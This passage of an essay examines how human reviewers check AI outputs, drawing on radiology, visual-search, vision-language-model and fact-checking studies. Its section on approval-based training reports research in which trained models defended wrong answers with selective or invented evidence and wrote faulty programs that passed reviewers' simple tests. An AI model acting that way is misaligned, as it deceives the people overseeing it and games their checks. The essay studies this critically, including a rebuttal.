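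The calculation depends most on the 80% figure, which is how accurate the radiologists were when the suggestion was right. Dratsch and colleagues didn't test them without suggestions. A correct suggestion presumably helps, so their unaided accuracy may well have been lower. Under the formula, a radiologist who disagrees with the system should follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall. A radiologist who would have been right less than 70% of the time alone should therefore have followed the system even at its true error rate. Accuracy that low is quite possible for someone with five months' experience.

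The other simplifications matter less. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so the radiologist and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, but the odds of one being right rather than the other stay the same. If they tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, both sets of odds move further from even, but which one to follow doesn't change.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' decisions did not affect any patients. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic. It is harder to say whether they were irrational, because the researchers made the system's early record misleading.

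### Errors people had already found

A stronger test is to give the same people the same images with and without an AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten readers from the breast screening programme of the NHS, Britain's health service. Their median experience was 14 years. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

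These readers were clearly able to see many of the cancers they later missed, which is the critics' second claim. Eye-tracking cameras recorded that, on the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity, so the AI's failure to flag the cancers probably also affected how the readers judged what they saw. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions didn't change how long or how often the readers fixated.

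The readers did much better when the AI raised a false alarm. Of 14 normal mammograms that it had marked, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. The AI's errors did harm only when its output looked ordinary. In breast screening, that usually means an unmarked image, since most women don't have cancer, whereas a mark gives the reader something specific to examine.

Part of this may have the less worrying explanation that readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more normal images, as they did. Every reader also worked without the AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second session. Taib and colleagues had also deliberately filled the set with the AI's mistakes, and it had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. When the AI flagged nothing, a reader who relied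 on it as much as would be sensible in a clinic might have relied on it too much here, as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions.

Another experiment bears on whether people fail to check AI outputs or check them and then defer to the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong without making them look odd. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they decided first and saw the advice afterwards, they switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 34%.

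The second figure is hard to explain as saved effort, because the radiologists had already read the images. Trust in the AI is an easier explanation, and it can be rational to change your mind because of a source you believe is accurate. How far that excuses the radiologists depends on what they knew about the AI.

In a later session, the radiologists also received heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI, and both figures fell by about half. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which people overrelied less when an explanation made checking easier. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since this session came last. The study had only six radiologists, so it is better evidence that order and explanations can matter than of how much they matter.

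### When the AI's description is wrong too

In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025) asked 276 people to find visual defects in video game screenshots, such as missing textures or objects that pass through walls. Participants sometimes had help from GPT-4o, which described each scene and gave a verdict on any defects. They scored 62.7% of the available points with its help and 41.3% without it.

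On screenshots where the model had missed a defect, people scored 24.6% with its help and 34.8% without it. The harm from a wrong verdict depended heavily on the description that came with it.

| What the model got wrong | Score without the model | Score with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only its verdict | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| Its description and its verdict | 30.6% | 9.8% |

An accurate description seems to have helped people see that the verdict was wrong. When the description was also wrong, the description and verdict could support each other, and few people found the real defects. A prior-driven error in a radiology report would often make both wrong, because a model that detects two normal kidneys where there is one will both describe and diagnose two normal kidneys.

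Zhang and colleagues also gave people design documents for some of the screenshots and more detail about possible defects. People who had both this information and the model scored 35.7% on the defects the model had missed, about the same as people who had neither. The independent information seems to have offset the effect of the model not flagging those defects. These comparisons are rough because each condition used a different set of 200 screenshots and participants spent about nine seconds on each one.

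Defenders of checking less can reply that even a good policy would produce this loss. The model detected defects with 97.1% accuracy in controlled conditions, while people without it scored about 41%. If we treat those figures as comparable, which is generous, the odds in a disagreement favour the model by nearly 50 to 1. Anyone who follows such a model will do badly on the cases where it is wrong, and a researcher who looks only at those cases will see what looks like bias.

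In real breast screening, AI support has been beneficial overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. If the radiologists became complacent, the AI's help more than made up for it, but they might have found even more cancers if they had searched unmarked images harder.

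### The low-prevalence effect

People miss things more often when those things are rare, even without an AI. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

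If the effect applies to AI outputs, reviewers will miss a larger fraction of the errors in a group where errors are uncommon. Reviewers would then check typical-looking outputs less because they look right, and would also be less likely to notice errors in the ones they did check.

Fleck and Mitroff tested one explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Their 20 participants searched for tools among toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Only ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

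| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants who could correct their answers at first missed about as many tools as those who could not, but often realised their mistake a moment later. Among those who could not, answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than answers before they found a tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually seen the tool, but had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent" and responded too soon.

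Participants' reversals of their own answers are some of the best evidence for the critics. Those who reversed an answer were judging it wrong by their own standards, so their misses can't all have been a deliberate decision to ignore weak evidence. They had also been warned that tools would be rare and told to resist answering automatically.

It is less clear how far this applies to radiologists. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own participants took under three seconds. They also noted that a large 2003 radiology study found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. People who approve short AI outputs one after another, with a single click each, probably work more like the participants than like radiologists.

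Haste does not fully explain these misses either. When Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers, people slowed down but still missed many rare targets. In another experiment, people searched for common and rare kinds of target in the same series of images, and missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. A general habit of answering "absent" too quickly would have affected all three kinds alike, because nobody knew which kind might come next. Reviewers who often catch one sort of AI error, such as a garbled sentence, may therefore miss a rarer sort in the same batch.

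As an AI becomes more accurate, errors become rarer and reviewers may miss a larger fraction of them. Fewer errors can still get through in total. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer misses 19% of them, as in Fleck and Mitroff's middle group without the correction key, 19 errors get through. If 20 are wrong and the reviewer misses 31%, about six do. The reviewer catches fewer errors in the second case, but the people who rely on the outputs are still better off.

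### How much evidence should a reviewer demand?

Missing a higher proportion of targets when they are rare isn't necessarily a mistake. *Signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides a way to calculate how strong the evidence should be before someone reports a target.

Suppose a fraction p of images contains a target. A miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. After examining an image, the observer should report a target if the expected cost of saying "absent" is greater than the expected cost of saying "present":

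P(target | image) × M > P(no target | image) × F

By Bayes' rule, the odds that there is a target are its prior odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is how many times more probable the image is with a target than without one. The observer should therefore report a target when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

If targets and empty images are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1, and the observer should report a target whenever the evidence favours one at all. If only 1% of images contain a target and the mistakes are still equally bad, the threshold is 99, so a person who demands much stronger evidence before reporting a target is following the theory. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1, and the same person is missing targets they should report.

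An invented example shows how much depends on these costs. A screener views images of 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon. How dangerous each bag looks to the screener follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average three standard deviations higher for bags with a weapon than for bags without one.

| Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
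|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 661 | 668 | about 1,320 |
| 99 | 51 | 12 | 63 | about 5,090 |

If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the ideal screener would miss half of the weapons. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed only 30% at 1% prevalence. In this model, that miss rate corresponds to a threshold of about 19, which would be right if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. They were still far too careless for an airport, where missing a gun is much more than five times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

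The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 AI outputs in the earlier example. If passing a wrong output and questioning a correct one do equal harm, a reviewer should require a likelihood ratio of 24 before calling a typical-looking output wrong, since 96% of such outputs are correct, but only 1.5 for an odd one. The evidence against the typical-looking output should therefore be 16 times stronger. If passing a wrong output does 24 times as much harm as questioning a correct one, the threshold for typical-looking outputs falls to 1, and the reviewer should question them on the slightest evidence of error.

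Critics therefore need to show that people don't adjust properly when misses have serious consequences. Fleck and Mitroff asked their participants to treat every tool as dangerous, but paid them a fixed $15 or gave them course credit, so a miss had no consequences for them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that the effect shrank when people were more motivated or were given false feedback about their performance, so they could have found at least some of the targets they missed. A defender would say that they had been saving effort while little was at stake, and a critic would say that professionals whose mistakes matter can't count on staying motivated all day.

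The theory also covers how to weigh evidence but not how much to look for, and a reviewer who has barely looked has little to weigh. A threshold of 24 justifies dismissing a faint doubt about a typical-looking report, but it gives no reason to leave the scan unopened. Whether to open it depends on the value of a check.

### Accepting what one already believes

Critics also cite *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked people to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even though they had been told to put their feelings aside and be fair. They looked for objections to the arguments they disliked and accepted the ones they liked with little criticism. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's.

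Many participants held their original views more strongly afterwards, especially those who knew the most about politics or had the strongest opinions to begin with. Knowledge may have helped them think of more objections without making them more inclined to object to their own side. A radiologist's expertise could work the same way. It could make her very good at finding errors in a surprising draft, but she might never think to use it on one that looks familiar.

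Kelly's defence of selective scrutiny requires people to become less confident in the beliefs they scrutinised less. Taber and Lodge's participants often became more confident in those beliefs, so the defence doesn't cover all of this behaviour. The analogy with reviewing AI outputs has limits, because a radiologist has no political stake in whether a kidney is normal and would generally prefer to know if a draft was wrong.

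Defenders can still reply that lighter checking alone doesn't prove bias. To show bias, a researcher needs a measure of what extra checking would have achieved, such as the cancers that Taib and colleagues' readers had found when working alone. A hospital could get a similar measure by planting known errors among the drafts.

Another eye-tracking study illustrates the reply. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system. Their gaze covered 11.1% of the breast area without the AI and 9.5% with it, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. Yet with the AI they got better at telling which women had cancer. Their score rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

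These radiologists looked at less of each image because they spent more of their time on the area containing the lesion. An AI can direct attention this way only to lesions it detects, and the readers in Taib and colleagues' study did worse on the cancers the AI had missed.

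## Whether AI errors gather in typical-looking outputs

Critics of light checking often say that AI errors cluster in typical-looking outputs. This can mean that most errors are in typical-looking outputs, or that a typical-looking output is more likely to be wrong than an odd one. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 66% of the errors are in typical-looking outputs, but an odd output is ten times as likely to be wrong as a typical-looking one.

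To estimate what it will miss if its radiologists only glance at typical-looking drafts, a hospital needs to know what share of all errors those drafts contain. The error rate in each kind of draft is more useful to a radiologist deciding which draft to open next.

Typical-looking outputs have a higher error rate than odd ones only if they make up a larger share of the errors than of the outputs. In the example, they make up 66% of the errors but 95% of the outputs, so their error rate is lower.

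When a model improves, the share of its errors found in typical-looking outputs can look alarming, even if those outputs are wrong less often. Suppose a newer model produces 990 typical-looking outputs, of which 30 are wrong, and ten odd ones, of which one is wrong. The error rate has fallen from 4% to 3% for typical-looking outputs and from 40% to 10% for odd ones, but the typical-looking outputs' share of all errors has risen from 66% to 97%.

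An odd output from the newer model is still about three times as likely to be wrong as a typical one, so it still makes sense to check the odd ones first. But doing so catches a much smaller share of the errors. With the older model, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs in this order finds about 22 of the 58 errors. With the newer model, the reviewer runs out of odd outputs after ten checks and finds only about four of the 31 errors in all 100.

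### Pictures that contradict expectations

Typical-looking outputs are the riskier group only if the expected answer is wrong unusually often. The clearest case is when the inputs are unusual, which researchers have tested by altering pictures of familiar things.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered images so that animals had an extra leg, the Adidas logo had an extra stripe, and chessboards had missing pieces. They also altered images of flags, game boards, optical illusions and grids with a repeating pattern. They then asked five leading models neutral questions about the images, such as how many legs the animal had.

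The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17%, and only 2% for animals. Of their answers about the altered pictures, 76% would have been right for the usual version. These made up about nine in ten of the wrong answers.

The models' image-processing components had apparently encoded the extra legs, because Vo and colleagues could recover the correct number from these components 95% of the time. Familiar surroundings seem to have contributed to the errors. When the researchers removed the background, average accuracy rose to 38% and the usual answer became less than half as common.

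Newer models do better on this kind of question, but the pattern remains. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the wrong answers about altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number.

The models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part missing, and for 22% to 36% of those with added parts. If medical images follow the same pattern, describing an organ the patient doesn't have is a particularly likely kind of typical-looking error in a draft.

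Models that did well on normal pictures did not always do well on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones, behind two open-weight models. Most of these results come from models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only about four percentage points.

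Other tests support the same conclusion, though their scores are hard to compare. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78% on original pictures to 47% on altered ones. The questions mentioned what is usually true, which may have encouraged the model to repeat it. In *SABRE* (2026), by Lan, Sun and colleagues, six recent models scored between 18% and 31% on a new set of surprising pictures. The test was demanding because it kept only questions that another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had answered wrongly, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in general.

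In *Chartographer* (2026), when researchers changed a chart but kept the question, some models also repeated the answer that fit the original chart. Training on a specific weakness helps, but only narrowly. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training two small models to count legs on simple drawings raised their scores on altered animals from zero to between 22% and 35%, but gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent.

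Mayer and colleagues tested 25 models on real medical images, so the models could not have been reacting to traces of editing. The models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare variants. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors on rare variants matched ordinary anatomy.

### How many inputs have to be unusual?

These experiments show what happens when an input is unusual. Whether typical-looking outputs are the riskier group also depends on how common unusual inputs are. The results of Alzahrani and colleagues allow a rough calculation.

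Suppose a reviewer sees only a model's answers and knows the usual count for each object. An answer looks typical to this reviewer only if it gives the usual count. On normal pictures, where the usual count is correct, the model gives it 91.6% of the time. On altered pictures, where the usual count is always wrong, the model gives it 39.1% of the time, the correct count 49.5% of the time, and some other wrong count 11.4% of the time.

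If a fraction u of the pictures are altered, the error rates are

typical-looking: 0.391u / (0.916(1 − u) + 0.391u)

odd: (0.084(1 − u) + 0.114u) / (0.084(1 − u) + 0.609u)

| Altered pictures in the batch | Error rate, typical-looking | Error rate, odd | Share of errors that look typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 94% | 4% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 66% |
| 75% | 56% | 22% | 73% |

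Typical-looking answers become riskier than odd-looking ones only when about half of the pictures are altered. The threshold is nearly the same for GPT-5 on the real medical images from Mayer and colleagues. It is about 36% for the models that Vo and colleagues tested, because those models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures and so gave fewer wrong answers that looked odd.

The calculation supports light checking more than its critics might expect. When unusual inputs are rare, even models that very often fall back on the usual answer produce few typical-looking errors. If 1% of the pictures are altered, a model that gives the usual count is right more than 99% of the time. Most errors are miscounts of unaltered pictures, and they look odd because they differ from the usual count.

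But better models are likely to stop making those miscounts. If a model made no mistakes on normal pictures and was no better on altered ones, 77% of its errors would look typical, however rare the altered pictures were. The share of errors that look typical can therefore be high even in everyday work. A high share is not enough to reverse the error rates, because even correct answers on unusual inputs look odd, and some odd answers will be wrong.

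The horseshoe kidney shows how demanding this is. Suppose a model reads the scans of 100,000 patients, 200 of whom have this fused kidney. It reports two separate kidneys for 192 of the 200 (96%, as in the tests by Mayer and colleagues) and recognises the other eight. If it makes no other mistakes, every odd report is correct and all 192 errors look typical. About 0.2% of the typical-looking reports are then wrong and none of the odd ones are, so the error rates have reversed.

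Now suppose that the model also reports a fused kidney in just one of the almost 100,000 patients who don't have one. One of its nine odd reports (11%) is then wrong, so an odd report is again much more likely to be wrong than a typical-looking one.

### What current models still get wrong

Tests with altered pictures are designed to provoke prior-driven errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects a broader range of failures. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and tested 18 current models on them.

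The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose wording had changed.

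This suggests that critics should not treat prior-driven errors as the normal case. The 8% is approximate, because another AI model sorted the errors by cause, and some of the visual mistakes may also have come from priors. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and chose ones where failure would surprise people. Their results therefore show weaknesses of current models rather than the mix of errors in a hospital or a software company.

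Many of the mistakes would still look ordinary to a reviewer who saw only the answer. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If a model counts seven keys in a photograph, that answer looks ordinary whether the photograph shows seven keys or eight. When nobody expects a particular answer, wrong and correct answers look equally typical, so a reviewer can't tell which ones to check from how they look.

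Counting is a large part of this problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 visual questions on all three attempts. For counting questions, the figure was 62%. These results predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that ranked first in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.

Reviewers may also misjudge which outputs need checking if they go by what they would find difficult themselves. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. A radiologist might therefore examine an AI's subtle diagnosis closely but accept its wrong count of lymph nodes.

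The wording of an answer is only a limited guide to whether it is wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases where they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't record how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, even for Anthropic's models.

Comparing two models' answers can make a shared error look more typical. In one group of four closely related questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they rarely failed the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, similarly found that when at least five models failed a task, typically about 80% of them failed for the same reason. A reviewer who expects an answer because another AI gave it may be more confident in an error that both models share.

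### Training that rewards approval

Training may also make errors look typical. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. People can reward only what looks right to them, so a model can get better ratings either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that people don't notice.

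The share of errors barely differs between these outcomes. Suppose training changes 15 of the 20 odd-looking errors in the example of 1,000 outputs. It might turn them into correct, typical-looking outputs, or make them look typical but leave them wrong.

| | Wrong, typical-looking | Wrong, odd | Share of errors that look typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 of 950 (4.0%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 66% |
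| 15 errors corrected | 38 of 965 (3.9%) | 5 of 35 (14%) | 88% |
| 15 errors disguised | 53 of 965 (5.5%) | 5 of 35 (14%) | 91% |

Training that corrects errors and training that disguises them both raise the share to about 90%. Correcting errors makes the outputs better, but disguising them leaves just as many errors and makes typical-looking outputs less reliable. To tell which has happened, a researcher has to know whether the outputs are correct as well as whether people approve of them.

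In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct hardly rose.

The share of wrong outputs that people accepted also rose, from 41% to 65% in the story task and by 18 points in programming. In one version of the story task, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

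This result would be a serious problem for light checking if it were typical of RLHF, but later work has weakened it considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. For instance, the training cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, so it could improve its ratings only by arguing more persuasively. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

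*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general concern. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test of product advice, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. These are measures of misleading language, so they don't show how many more errors would get past a reviewer.

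When AI training mainly rewards people's approval, there is good reason to expect some pressure towards errors that look plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of how strong that pressure is. It should be weaker where developers can reward correctness directly, for example by running a program against tests that cover the whole specification. To reverse the error rates in the example, training would have to make 19 of the 20 odd-looking errors look typical while leaving the correct odd outputs looking odd.

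### Judging the answer alone or with the image in view

So far, the reviewer in these calculations has judged an output by comparing it with what is usual. "Two ears" is a typical answer for a rabbit, but it is an obvious mistake to someone looking at a picture of a rabbit with four ears.

In the study by Alzahrani and colleagues, people saw each picture for only a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. Suppose half of a batch is altered, and a reviewer who can see the pictures notices 97.5% of the wrong answers and doubts no correct ones. About 1% of the answers that still look right would be wrong, compared with 30% of the typical-looking answers when the reviewer can't see the pictures.

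If reviewers glance at the image before making a full check, they expect the output to match this rabbit rather than rabbits in general, and most prior-driven errors then look odd. An early glance can therefore make the defenders' rule work even for inputs that would otherwise reverse it.

This works better when reviewers can see the evidence quickly. The 97.5% combines the votes of 25 people, so a single reviewer would do somewhat worse. On the test by Vo and colleagues, people with limited time scored from about 45% to 96%. A sixth finger is obvious in a photograph, but someone glancing at a scan may not see a small tumour. In the mammogram study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers who had the images still missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

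The same distinction applies to text, where a sentence that misreports another paper can look ordinary until someone opens that paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent scientific papers and tested how many of the errors twelve AI reviewing systems would find. The systems generally detected more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, as the defenders would expect.

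In the astrophysics papers, the one system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. In the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature better, the same system found 53%, but several others did at least as well without being required to open the sources. Expectations can substitute well for evidence when they rest on detailed knowledge of the case.

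The expected answer can also be correct even when the model made little use of the evidence. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine commercial models on medical images that showed a lesion, and the models answered correctly for 83% to 89% of them. After the researchers erased the lesions, the models still reported them in 41% to 62% of the images, compared with 9% to 31% of images that had never contained a lesion.

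Imperfect editing might explain some of this, but the nine models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on the 20 images whose edits specialists had accepted. So when such a model reports a real lesion, it may be relying partly on something else in the picture. That becomes dangerous when the lesion and its usual surroundings no longer appear together, such as on a scan taken after a surgeon has removed the lesion.

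### Tasks in which typical-looking outputs are riskier

Errors are most likely to gather in typical-looking outputs when the AI is used on a collection of unusual cases. A clinic for people with suspected kidney malformations might find that half of its patients have unusual anatomy, even though such anatomy is rare in the general population. If GPT-5 performed as it did on the images that Mayer and colleagues used, about 38% of its typical-looking answers would be wrong, and about 38% of its odd ones. If more than half of the patients had unusual anatomy, typical-looking answers would be wrong more often than odd ones.

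The same could happen in software. Suppose a company's financial year starts in April and an AI system keeps writing code that starts it in January. The correct code will look odder than the faulty code to a reviewer who doesn't know the company's rule. If most of the changes in a batch depend on that date, the reviewer will check the correct changes most closely.

A reviewer may also know, for example from a patient's record, that one input is unusual even if the rest of the batch is not. The usual answer then deserves more suspicion than other answers. For altered pictures in Alzahrani and colleagues' results, the usual count was always wrong, while about 19% of the other answers were wrong.

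For tasks such as counting cells or measuring nodules, people often have no firm expectation about the answer. Typical-looking outputs are then neither safer nor riskier than others, because a wrong measurement usually looks no different from a correct one.

In most routine work, such as general radiology, the typical answer is usually right, and models still make some strange mistakes. Odd outputs should therefore still be more likely to be wrong than typical ones, even if nearly all the errors that get through look typical. This depends on how often unusual cases arise and how the particular model fails on them, so a hospital or company would need its own figures for both to confirm it.

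## Whether reviewers know how often typical outputs are wrong

A reviewer whose employer has no such figures has to estimate how often typical-looking outputs are wrong. The case for checking these outputs less works only if that estimate is roughly right. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 4% of the typical-looking ones are wrong. A reviewer who thinks the figure is 0.4% will value a check on one of them at a tenth of what it is worth.

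Reviewers can also know the correct error rate and use it badly. An experiment on fact-checking shows how people respond to accurate error rates.

### People who had the right error rates

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and could search the web. A right answer earned 35 cents, and accurate answers also improved the chance of winning $20.

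Beside each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true, which GPT-4o had produced without web access. The probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the statements with a probability of 70% were true. The researchers explained this, tested whether participants understood it, and showed them the right answer after every statement. Someone who saw "81%" therefore knew that the AI's best guess, "true", had a 19% chance of being wrong.

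| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants did better than the AI when it was unsure, but when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to always follow it. Over all the statements, these gains and losses almost cancelled out. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for someone who always followed the AI.

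Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But the overall effect of seeing the AI's probabilities was small. In a second experiment, with 2,000 people, participants who saw them spent about 45 seconds on a statement, compared with 48 seconds for those who didn't, and scored 9% to 11% lower on three measures of effort.

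The lost effort did little harm to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they found out themselves. Seeing the AI's probabilities lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false. The harm may be greater in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%.

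Most of the avoidable errors came from participants' overconfidence in their own information. When they reported that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that perfect use of the available information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting participants' neglect of the AI's information by only 0.1.

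To see how this works, suppose that true and false statements are equally common. The AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, while your own search, taken alone, suggests 70%. If the two sources are independent, you should add their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) with equal weight:

ln(0.2/0.8) + ln(0.7/0.3) = −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54

This corresponds to a probability of about 37%, so you should answer "false". According to a simple model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted, participants gave the AI's log-odds a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Those weights give a probability of 56%, which changes the answer to "true".

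Professional radiologists seem to make a different mistake. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.87, which is close to correct, but gave the AI's information only 0.26. They would also have overruled the AI in this example, because they trusted it too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

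When the AI was confident, the participants' checking mostly didn't help. Even the best way of combining their judgements with the AI's probabilities was no more accurate on those statements than the AI alone. These results count against the simple view that people check too little because the AI seems confident.

The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the remaining statements along with the AI's probability. In the second experiment, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. Hiding the probability from people who judged the remaining statements made almost no difference.

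Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Under the best policy, people would judge only 13.9% of the statements, and accuracy would be 86.7%, barely higher than Sol's alone. Sol's true accuracy may also be higher than measured. When the researchers examined 20 of its supposed errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

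This is good evidence for checking typical-looking outputs less, but the setting was favourable because participants had a number for each statement. Most reviewers have only an impression of how an output looks.

### When nobody has calibrated the AI

GPT-4o's raw scores were not calibrated, so Agarwal and colleagues sorted them into 200 groups and used the share of true statements in each group as the probability. They could do this because they had the right answer for every statement, including those with confident scores. An organisation that checks only odd outputs doesn't have the equivalent information about typical ones.

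Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about can backfire if its confidence is not calibrated. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence for a group of statements of which only 60% are true. The policy would leave these statements to the AI, although people who knew the true figure would have judged them more accurately. A tendency to trust the AI less than its stated confidence warrants was a mistake in the experiment, but it could protect people when the AI is overconfident.

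Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggerating the AI's confidence, because people gave the AI too little weight. If people always took the exaggerated figures at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%. But once they learned what the figures really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with unexaggerated figures.

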